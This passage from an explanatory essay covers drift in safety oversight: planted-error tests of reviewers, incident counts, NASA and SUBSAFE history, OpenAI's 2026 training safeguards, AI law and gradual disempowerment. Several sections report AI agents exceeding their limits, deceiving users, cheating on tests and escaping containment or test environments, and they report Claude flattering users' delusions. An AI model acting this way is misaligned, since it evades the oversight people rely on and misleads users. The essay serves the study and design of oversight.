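The scores still overstated how well screeners detected real items. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for the projected images, some of which look artificial. The scores also rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognize the images, since the airport had to replace only a tenth of them each year. The data did not include false alarms.

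Planting errors also changes the behavior it measures. People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, and one purpose of the projected images is to make threats appear more often. A company that plants errors in its reviewers' work for one month a year may therefore measure their checking when it is at its best.

The choice of planted errors also matters. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI review systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had created by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. Human reviewers may have different blind spots, but a test that plants only wrong numbers would not measure how well anyone notices a missing caveat.

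AI companies have begun to test their automated monitors by planting failures. Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable published test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

### How many planted errors are enough?

If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their measured catch rate is 80%, but luck could have moved it in either direction. A 95% confidence interval contains every true rate *p* that satisfies

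|0.80 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/50)

which gives a range of about 67% to 89%. Suppose the reviewers catch 36 of 50 in the next quarter. Their rate has apparently dropped by eight points, but the interval for the change runs from a fall of 25 points to a rise of 9.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 75%, the tester would need about 1,100 planted errors in each round. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% would take only about 80. Small tests can therefore detect a collapse in checking but not the small declines that make up drift. Tests in which people work without the tool have the same weakness. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 faulty cases and 100 clean ones could show that their example organization's skill is far below the level it needs, but could not detect the skill it loses in a single period.

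Repeating the test lets the tester look for a trend. If the true catch rate falls by two points a quarter and each test has 50 errors, the trend only just stands out from chance after eight tests, when reviewers are catching 66% of errors.

It may be more practical to set a minimum in advance. If the safety argument requires reviewers to catch at least 70% of errors, catching 40 out of 50 is not enough to show that they do. Catching 160 out of 200 is enough, because the interval runs from 74% to 85%. A fixed minimum also prevents a team from comparing each quarter only with the last one and accepting every small drop.

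### Counting incidents and near misses

An incident count is a lagging indicator because it records harm that has already happened. Near misses can warn of worse to come, but people have to notice and report them. Suppose an organization has 200 near misses in a year and staff report 10% of them, or 20. The next year it has 120 and staff report 30%, or 36. Reports have risen by 80% even though near misses have fallen by 40%.

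To separate the two effects, an auditor can search a sample of logs for near misses and check how many of them staff had reported. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) similarly proposes tracking defects in AI outputs by recording what kind of review each output received and how long the defect took to find.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows how much an incident count depends on disclosure. By mid-2026, METR had catalogued 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. Of the 24 it took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. That difference probably reflects how much the two companies had published more than how their agents behave. METR chose another 18 from its own tests, as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Companies reported the last two anonymously.

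The catalogue is more useful as a record of what agents have done than as a measure of how often they do it. In 25 cases, the agent both exceeded its limits and deceived someone, but it did not effectively disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs in any of them. A case of either in a later edition would be a warning, regardless of the total number of cases. But METR cannot rule out that companies have had much worse incidents that they missed or did not report.

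A count of incidents is more useful when reported with the number of runs reviewed. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found six, across three incidents, in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. That is about 4 in 100,000 runs. Anthropic could repeat the review next year and compare the rates, provided the tests had not become harder or easier to escape from.

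### Critical slowing down

A general warning sign would be valuable because it might work even when nobody had written down the right assumption. One candidate from physics and ecology is critical slowing down. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, so their fluctuations grow larger and last longer, as *Unifying deterministic and stochastic ecological dynamics via a landscape-flux approach* (2021) explains.

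In a simple model, a system carries a fraction *a* of each week's deviation from normal into the next week and adds a random shock with variance σ². The variance of the deviation is then σ²/(1 − *a*²). If *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the time for a disturbance to fade by half grows from one week to more than six, and the variance roughly quadruples.

A review queue behaves similarly. If reviewers can handle 100 outputs a day and 80 arrive, they clear a backlog of 100 in five days. If 95 arrive, they need 20 days. A manager could see the recovery time lengthen well before the backlog became permanent. But this works only if reviewers keep checking to the same standard. If they skim when the queue is long, the recovery time stays short even though their checking has become worse.

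Some organizational failures may have no tipping point to detect. Alaska Airlines lengthened its greasing interval in a few steps, and nothing suggests that its measurements began to fluctuate more. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) concluded in *Early warning signals* that some systems shift abruptly without first becoming slower to recover from disturbances, while others become slower to recover but never shift. According to *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019), some noisy systems fluctuate less before a shift.

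The method also needs long records, and a company with monthly figures has only 24 after two years. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) simulated a best case, in which a test sensitive enough to detect 90% of approaching shifts still had a false alarm rate of about 50%. Tests on real populations have also been disappointing. One example is *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), a study of honey bee colonies. For now, an organization can use recovery times to manage a queue, but should not count on them to warn of drift in general.

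### Goodhart's law

The main objection to safety indicators is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a company requires ten minutes per review, reviewers can leave the window open while they do something else. If it expects them to reject 5% of outputs, they can meet the quota by rejecting outputs for trivial errors. Some airports reward or penalize screeners for their scores on projected images, which gives them a reason to learn what the fakes look like.

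Mitchell and colleagues concede that their signatures have this weakness. They add that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could later use the data to judge performance.

However, some indicators are harder to game than others. A reviewer can leave a window open without reading the output, but usually has to read it to catch a realistic planted error. Measuring false alarms as well prevents anyone from scoring well by rejecting everything. The tests themselves also need checking, as airports check theirs by sending real items through security. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly recommends that developers who test AI systems with planted items measure both what the items fail to detect and how often they raise false alarms.

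An organization could also keep the results out of decisions about pay and promotion. This removes much of the incentive to cheat, but an indicator without consequences may be no more useful than the Bhopal audit. A better arrangement is for the results to affect a team's workload but not its members' bonuses. A team whose catch rate falls below the minimum receives fewer outputs to review until the rate recovers.

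Managers would then have a reason to manipulate the indicator, because a low score would slow their project. They could ask for planted errors that are easier to catch, or for a lower minimum score, much as somebody at Bhopal raised the alarm's threshold. Leveson suggests that an independent group may need to do the monitoring and decide on the response. That group would also have to choose which errors to plant.

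## Measures against drift and the evidence for them

An independent group that measures the safety margin also needs the power to act on what it finds. Barkett and colleagues warn that adding rules alone is unlikely to be enough, because normalization happens through people following the rules. Most of the promising remedies instead change who makes decisions, what decision-makers must prove, or what information they see.

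### Safety staff who can stop the work

After the submarine USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the US Navy created a program called SUBSAFE to make sure its submarines could keep water out and surface in an emergency. The managers who answer for a submarine's cost and schedule cannot waive its safety requirements unless separate engineering and safety staff agree. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Better steel and engineering must account for some of the improvement, but few safety programs have a record this good over 60 years.

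The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cited SUBSAFE as a model when it told NASA to create an independent technical authority. The authority would set technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly and have sole power to grant waivers. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this arrangement, managers with a launch date to meet could not have classed falling foam as a maintenance problem.

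NASA set up the authority in 2005 under its chief engineer, who appointed specialists for particular systems. About a year later, under a new administrator, NASA moved the authority into the space centers' engineering departments. This brought the specialists closer to the work, but also to the programs their centers depended on.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned parts of the fuel tank that could still shed foam. Their votes could not stop the launch, because the administrator, Michael Griffin, could overrule them, and he did. He argued that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that waiting would create worse schedule pressure later. The two officials did not appeal, and Discovery returned safely. One safe flight doesn't show that Griffin was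 right, but he had heard the objection from the people who held it. William Lucas said he had not heard objections that way in 1986.

Leveson and colleagues simulated the 2005 arrangement under many assumptions. In about three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk down for a long time. In the rest, it gained influence quickly and then collapsed.

NASA's experience with Boeing's Starliner capsule suggests that such an authority does not remove the pressure. The agency launched two astronauts on it in June 2024, although thrusters had failed on an earlier uncrewed flight. More thrusters failed as the capsule approached the space station, and NASA returned it to Earth without the astronauts. In February 2026 the agency classified the flight in its most serious mishap category, and the investigators criticized leadership and culture as well as hardware.

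Barkett and colleagues want AI companies to have safety staff whose reporting line is insulated from release dates. These staff could halt a release, and managers under pressure to ship could not overrule them. This power can weaken even if the rules stay the same. A company can cut the staff's budget or promote the ones who rarely object. The staff may also not use the power, like the workers at NUMMI who had permission to stop the line but did not.

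### Proof of safety and approvals that expire

Before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers were expected to show that launching was unsafe. One measure against drift is to reverse this burden of proof, so that whoever wants to proceed has to show that it is safe. Nobody can prove safety with certainty, so the rule is only usable if the organization says in advance what evidence will be enough, such as a minimum catch rate on planted errors. Barkett and colleagues add that each more capable AI system should need its own evidence, with earlier releases treated as "precedent rather than proof".

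Exceptions can have an expiry date, after which the original rule applies again unless somebody makes a new case. NASA could have used this before the Columbia accident, when over a third of its most serious waivers had gone ten years without a review. But a two-year limit on all 3,233 of them would have meant about 31 renewals a week, and the people signing them would have been unlikely to think hard about each. Expiry did not help with the O-rings, because Lawrence Mulloy waived the launch constraint separately for each of six flights. Each time a waiver lapsed, he signed another. An expiry date works better if each renewal requires new evidence or a more senior signature than the last.

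In a pre-mortem, a technique from the psychologist Gary Klein, the members of a team imagine that their project has already failed and write down why. The exercise lets people criticize a plan when they would otherwise feel disloyal doing so. Barkett and colleagues propose that AI developers write out the chain of decisions that could lead to the failure, which exposes unstated assumptions about acceptable risk. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the method in 2010 and found that it lowered people's confidence in a plan more than other methods did, such as listing pros and cons. Lower confidence helps against false assurance but doesn't by itself make the plan better. Teams that run pre-mortems repeatedly may also write down much the same reasons each time.

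A safety case is a written, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil installations after the Piper Alpha platform burned in 1988, killing 167 people. The operator must explain why the installation is safe, whereas a checklist can only show that it meets the rules.

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer had completed a safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the manufacturer had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% unclassified. The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case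 as paperwork instead of using it to test that assumption. Haddon-Cave suggested calling such documents "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for danger instead of reassurance.

### Keeping reviewers alert

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organizations rotate reviewers to protect their attention, train them to recognize fatigue, and maintain their skills in the work itself. These are proposals, but experiments in other fields have tested several of them or similar measures.

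A trial in English breast screening centers tested a simple remedy for fatigue. Two readers usually read each batch of mammograms in the same order, so both might be tired when they reached the same women. For half of the batches, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) had the second reader reverse the order. Among nearly 1.2 million women, the readers detected cancer in 0.88% with the reversed order and 0.87% with the usual one, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial did not test rotation between jobs or habituation over months, but its result suggests that a sensible idea about attention can make no difference in practice.

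Simple arithmetic helps justify auditing long runs of approvals. If 5% of outputs are wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of those, the reviewer rejects 4% of outputs. The chance that the reviewer approves the next 100 outputs is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 1.7%. Over 1,000 reviews, however, nearly half of these reviewers will have a run of 100 approvals. A run therefore justifies rechecking a sample of the outputs, but not accusing anyone. If reviewers learn that 100 straight approvals trigger an audit, some will reject a harmless output at number 99 to avoid one.

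There is better, though mixed, evidence for asking reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. In an experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared this with other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice. With these methods, participants relied less on wrong advice than when the AI gave its answer with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, which suggests that a company introducing the measure would soon face complaints.

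In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tested the same order of work with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Recording a finding first did not slow them down. Deciding first seems to make reviewers anchor on their own answer instead of the AI's. That is worthwhile if the AI's errors are the main danger, but it reduces accuracy if the AI is usually better than the reviewer.

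Regular work without AI can restore attention and preserve skill. In a 1996 flight simulator study, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy gave participants back manual control of the gauges for ten minutes, and the participants caught more of the software's failures after it took over again. To preserve skill, practice has to cover the skills that need preserving. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation reduced. The pilots' hand flying was mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, choosing the next step and recognizing a failed instrument. Similarly, a programmer who writes a little code by hand every Friday may still write code easily but lose the ability to diagnose a fault in a large system.

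A busy manager can easily cut these practice sessions, because skipping one has no visible effect. The sessions also slow the work, and if the AI is more accurate than the people, customers get worse results on those days. Training on old cases avoids the worse results but still takes time.

### Getting warnings to people who can act

On December 1, 1974, a TWA jet descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

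This accident led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots would not readily report their own mistakes to the FAA, which could punish them, so NASA has run the system since 1976. Its staff remove names from reports, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that a pilot reports within ten days. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents. The system has collected well over a million reports and issued many warnings. But people choose whether to report, so no one can tell from the totals how often errors happen, let alone how many accidents the system has prevented.

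Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar system for AI. But it may be hard to explain an incident from a report about an agent without the developer's records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, mention an agent with access to a user's computer whose changes left the computer unusable. The user could report the damage, but finding the cause might require the agent's instructions, its written reasoning and a log of each command. Existing AI incident databases are voluntary and usually lack such sensitive material. Ezell and colleagues propose that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request.

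Managers can check some of their summaries against the raw records. If one summary in 20 omits an important caveat, a manager who checks 20 summaries a month has a 64% chance of checking at least one faulty one. This takes an hour or two, and it needs a fixed place in the calendar because the summaries were supposed to save managers this work.

When managers must answer dissent in writing, an objection is less likely to be lost before it reaches senior management. Under NASA's current project rules, when time permits, the two sides of a disagreement write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. They send the document to the next level of management and notify the level above that. In 1986 such a rule would have sent Thiokol's objection to the managers above Stanley Reinartz, who chose not to pass it on. It would have helped Rodney Rocha less, because he never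 sent the warning he wrote about Columbia. People who fear for their jobs need protection before they can use such a process, and managers can fall into giving every objection the same written answer.

Outside investigators can examine records that a company would prefer to summarize. After the Hugging Face breach, Mowshowitz pointed out that METR's report quoted the models' reasoning word for word, while OpenAI's report contained almost none of it. But METR depended on OpenAI for access, and OpenAI chose the dates that METR examined. Barkett and colleagues prefer the model of the NTSB, which is independent of the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full. They also want AI evaluators to have access that does not depend on the developer's cooperation and funding that does not come from the developer.

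### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI's 2026 changes combine several of these measures. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, the company's leaders could accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversaw their decisions. The safety staff could advise against a release but not stop it.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes in detail the guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026 for training its most capable models. Before a reinforcement learning run starts or continues, the team must write a safety case. Another team member writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in it, and the team must reply. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a research head or vice president, any of whom can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run answers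 for the safety case in performance reviews, and there must be a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new vulnerability undermines the safety case. OpenAI was still introducing these rules when it published them, and it describes full safety cases as something it is working toward.

Giving each reviewer a veto is a strong protection because one doubtful reviewer can block approval. But all the reviewers are executives of a company that wants to train the model. None of them fits the Columbia board's description of an authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule.

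OpenAI added the wider framework in November. A model now moves through three stages, and the model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before each move, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026):

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees, in their ordinary work | Alignment, automated filters and monitoring |
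| Release | The public | Alignment, automated filters and later investigation |

The review before internal use may matter most for drift. At that point the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, but a busy team may see this as a minor step because no customer is involved. Employees can also nominate any safety incident for publication. If people disagree about publishing it, the Safety Advisory Group decides, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports.

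OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system cuts off the model itself, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If the system fails, the models' output stops too. This is a sensible default because somebody will notice and fix a broken safeguard that interrupts their work.

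A faster way to stop a run helps only once somebody has decided to stop it. In the September incident, the run continued for two and a half hours after a person began reviewing the alert. Some of that delay may have been mechanical, since the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also includes the words "kill switch failed". Under the September guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time, which addresses the human part of the delay.

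The effect of that rule depends on what counts as a response. If acknowledging the alert were enough, the rule would have changed nothing in September. If the run had to pause unless staff could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false, the run would have stopped about two hours earlier. This second version reverses the burden of proof, and it would also have applied to the alert of June 27, when staff advised that the evaluation could continue. But it makes false alarms more disruptive, which gives researchers a reason to ask for a less sensitive monitor.

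These rules are all too new to have a track record. After a year, OpenAI could publish how many runs were stopped by a veto or an unanswered alert, and how many dissent reports changed a safety case.

### What the law requires

Legal duties are harder to drop than a company's own promises, though so far they cover only part of the problem.

| Law | Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
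| California, SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Report serious incidents; the code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Design systems so that people can oversee them effectively | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 for most uses |
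| New York, RAISE Act | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Due to apply from January 2027 |

The European duty on human oversight comes closest to addressing habituated review. Mitchell and colleagues explain that it requires overseers to be able to detect anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and override the system. They note that such frameworks contain little about whether people can realistically do this at each decision.

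California's law covers fewer incidents than its name for them suggests. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe that has begun to happen. A near miss counts mainly if a model deceived its developer in a way that revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during tests designed to provoke it is exempt. An aviation reporting system with that threshold would not have covered the United crew's escape in 1974. Singer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California still has to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. According to EconoTimes, the state sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped test environments, and asked for a court order requiring safeguards.

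OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets its Californian and European duties. In it, OpenAI promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, along with foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning "may no longer hold". This resembles Leveson's method of monitoring assumptions, and it would give an approval an expiry condition. However, the risk assessments mainly cover released models, and internal ones only in some cases. The July and September incidents both involved models in research.

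Britain relies on persuasion for now. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), acknowledges that risks now emerge earlier, during development, but says the institute is not trying to impose requirements.

### Can safeguards cause accidents?

Perrow would expect many of these measures to backfire, because a safeguard is another part that can fail and can interact with the rest of the system in unforeseen ways. He cites the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where builders added metal plates as a late safety measure. In 1966 one came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Similarly, NASA raised the pressure of a leak test to reveal bad O-rings, but the test blew holes in the putty that shielded them. Dekker likewise objects that the protective structure contributes to the drift, as it did with Alaska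 Airlines' jackscrews.

Extra reviewers can also make one another less careful. Suppose one reviewer misses 20% of errors. Two equally careful reviewers, working independently, would miss only 4%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 55%, together they miss about 20%, so the organization gets the same protection as before at twice the cost. It may also feel safe enough to speed up the work.

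Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, gave the best-known reply. From the 1980s they studied organizations that ran dangerous technology with few accidents, such as air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers, and their work became known as high-reliability theory. They found that these organizations constantly trained and looked for small failures, and let whoever knew most make decisions, whatever their rank. On one carrier, a seaman reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where an engine could suck it in. Officers diverted airborne aircraft to land bases until the crew found the tool, and commended the seaman in a ceremony the next day. Extra checks worked there because people expected one another to use them and rewarded those who did.

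High-reliability research has the opposite sampling problem from research on drift. It studied organizations that had succeeded, so it could not show how many others did the same things and failed. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to compare high-reliability theory with Charles Perrow's normal accident theory. There had been no accidental nuclear detonation, so the record should have favored high-reliability theory. But Sagan found many near misses, some caused by safeguards, and organizations that had been slow to learn from them. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better.

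AI companies also differ from aircraft carriers in ways that weaken the reply. A carrier's crew practices the same operations thousands of times on equipment that changes slowly, while an AI developer changes its models every few months. An AI developer also has rivals and could lose customers to them if it paused work to look into a problem, whereas the Navy loses no customers when it suspends flights to look for a missing tool.

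Perrow's objection applies more strongly to some measures than to others. Another reviewer, monitor or committee is one more part that can interact with the rest of the system, whereas removing a capability usually makes the system simpler. Training a model without live internet access removes one way it could do harm, and an agent without access to the bank account can't make a payment even if its reviewer is tired. An automatic pause adds machinery, but it also gives people time to think, which loosens the tight coupling that Perrow considered dangerous. These measures can erode too, usually when somebody asks for a temporary exception to finish a task, but an auditor can find a connection that should not exist much more easily than a reviewer who has stopped paying attention.

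## Does drift explain a gradual loss of human influence over institutions?

Investigators, courts and regulators can correct a drifting organization only while people still control these overseers. In gradual disempowerment, people would lose that control too, step by step, which at first sight looks like drift across a whole society.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that economies, states and cultures roughly give people what they want, and offers two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more, although it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

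In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Companies sell coffee to people with wages to spend on it. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate, and even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces.

The next premise is that AI reduces this need. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people could move to other work, but AI may become better or cheaper than people at nearly all cognitive work. A state that raises most of its taxes from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens educated or content. The closest precedent is the "rentier state", which relies on income from oil or similar sources and tends to answer less to its citizens. Norway is an exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it still taxes its workers.

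Competition then favors organizations that rely less on people. A company that insists on close human review may lose business to one that doesn't, and governments fear falling behind rival states. Firms also stop training people for work they expect AI to take over.

Finally, each system can weaken the others. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people keep their spending power but come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies that profit from AI can also spend the money on lobbying and influencing public opinion, as the tobacco industry did. Eventually people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", even though no AI system has tried to seize power.

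Each link is plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how strong any of them is. The conclusion that the loss would be effectively irreversible depends on most of the links being strong at once.

### A benefits office in three stages

Suppose a benefits office decides 10,000 claims a month. At first, an AI system recommends a decision on each claim and one of 40 caseworkers makes the final decision. A backlog builds up, so the office lets the AI decide and keeps ten people to hear appeals. Then the appeals pile up. An audit finds that a second AI system judges appeals more accurately than the staff do, so the office gives that system the appeals and keeps two people for the 200 hardest cases.

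| | AI advises | AI decides, people hear appeals | AI decides and hears most appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a decision | Six weeks | One day | One day |
| Wrong decisions left standing each month | 400 | 300 | 250 |
| Cases a person decides each month | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Staff who can decide cases | 40 | 10 | 2 |

These invented figures favor the AI because influence is different from accuracy. The office has improved twice by the measures managers usually report.

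Suppose a rule says that claimants who miss an appointment lose a month's payment. Caseworkers who keep meeting people who were in the hospital that day will make exceptions, and may complain until somebody changes the rule. The AI applies the rule correctly every time. If the government later wants a harsher rule, it no longer needs 40 caseworkers willing to enforce it. Caseworkers can also use their discretion to favor people they like, so some claimants would be better off with the AI.

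Much of this looks like drift. Each step was a reasonable answer to a real problem. The pressure came from backlogs and budgets, although a benefits office has no competitors and could resist that pressure more easily than a company. The office also changed what it promised claimants, from a person deciding every claim to a person hearing every appeal, and then to a person looking at unusual cases. Because the office examined its record before the last step, the case comes fairly close to Vaughan's sequence.

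*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds a feedback loop in which institutions bypass human judgment because they see it as an expensive bottleneck, and each time they do, they become less able to exercise it. The evidence that people lose skills this way is mixed so far, but the office would have too few caseworkers even if they kept their skills. If each caseworker can decide 250 claims a month, the remaining two could cover only 5% of the work without the AI.

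Safeguards also contribute to the drift, as maintenance committees did when they lengthened the greasing intervals for jackscrews. Appeals were meant to correct first decisions, but another AI system now decides most of them. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this, writing that review of AI decisions "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition". If one supplier built both systems, the second may interpret the rule the same way as the first.

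### A loss without an accident

The benefits office has no equivalent of Rasmussen's boundary of acceptable performance, and a whole economy may not have one either. Suppose people own 90% of all wealth and their assets grow by 5% a year, while the assets that AI systems control for their own purposes grow by 10%. People's share falls below half in the 48th year, when they are about ten times richer than at the start. The share never drops by much more than one percentage point in a year, and nothing marks the year when people become minority owners.

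*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) comes closer to setting a boundary by counting surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and cannot realistically restore it. The benefits office could still hire 38 caseworkers, so it has not reached that point. But restoring the old system gets harder as fewer people train for the work, and no single refusal to hire would show that restoring it had become impossible. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns of the same difficulty in armed forces, where people might not notice small losses of control until they had given up their authority.

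An accident also brings in outsiders. The Challenger Commission could question NASA's managers and publish their answers without the shuttle program's permission. An inquiry into the benefits office would need legislators who could understand its rules without relying on the same AI to explain them. It would also need a reason to start, and faster decisions with fewer errors do not provide one.

Drift theory has another gap here, because it mostly describes people who do not want the result. Vaughan could argue against the claim that managers knowingly gambled with Challenger, partly because losing a shuttle was a disaster for NASA too. Her reasoning doesn't carry over to a company that sells the appeals system, or to a minister who would like fewer exceptions. They may see exactly what claimants are losing and continue to benefit from it, in which case local rationality would be too charitable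 an explanation.

The standard for judging the loss may also change. NASA's norm for acceptable erosion shifted over the years while the pressure at which an O-ring failed stayed the same, and a failure eventually showed that the norm was wrong. No comparable physical limit defines how much say people should have over their institutions. Culture shapes what people want, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, and AI may come to shape culture. If claimants in 2060 have never dealt with a caseworker and do not miss it, they may have adapted to a loss, or they may have sensibly stopped caring about something that no longer matters.

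One way to judge a loss of influence is by the values people held at the start, which keeps the standard fixed even if their values change. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) does this in a mathematical model of a person who takes advice from an AI. It measures how much of what the person originally wanted they can still get through their own choices, and leaves changes in those wants to later work. However, judging by starting values would also count every sincere change of mind as a possible loss.

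### Kasirzadeh's tipping point

An earlier account of slow AI risk fits drift better because it ends in a collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

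Her illustration is set in 2040. By then AI has helped spread manipulation and surveillance, eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and made household devices easy to hack. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and governments busy with their own crises cannot organize a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

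Resilience here is a safety margin for a whole society. Like the missed greasing on flight 261, the cyberattack is an ordinary shock that becomes a disaster because earlier changes have removed the tolerance for it. The NTSB could calculate how much wear the jackscrew's threads would withstand, whereas Kasirzadeh leaves it to other research to find society's thresholds. She answers the objection that her model is too complex to predict anything by arguing that complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. That is a sensible research plan, but the hypothesis remains untested for now, and if the collapse came, there might be nobody left who could investigate it.

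### What researchers have measured

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own or their actions do not fit their values. An AI model rated each conversation for its potential to cause any of these.

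Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might badly distort a user's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were being stalked or had a divine mission. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software, which accounted for roughly 40% of use.

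The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%, for instance by sending a message that Claude drafted and then regretting it. Both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following advice may never tell the chatbot.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected a change in the models, in the users, or only in the kind of user who leaves a rating.

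The ratings are more relevant to drift. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than to others. Approval was also above average when users had come to believe something false, but well below average when they had made judgments or taken actions against their own values, which they often regretted. This resembles Dekker's feedback imbalance, since people feel the benefit at once and may never notice the loss. Training models on such ratings alone could make the problem worse. In an artificial test, however, a scoring model of the kind Anthropic uses in training did little to encourage or discourage disempowering answers.

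The study provides little evidence about institutions because it covers one company's product and looks at each conversation in isolation. Its definition also leaves out whether the world responds to what people want, so a claimant could meet all three conditions for being empowered and still have no say over the benefits office's rules. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the study is not an independent test of that paper.

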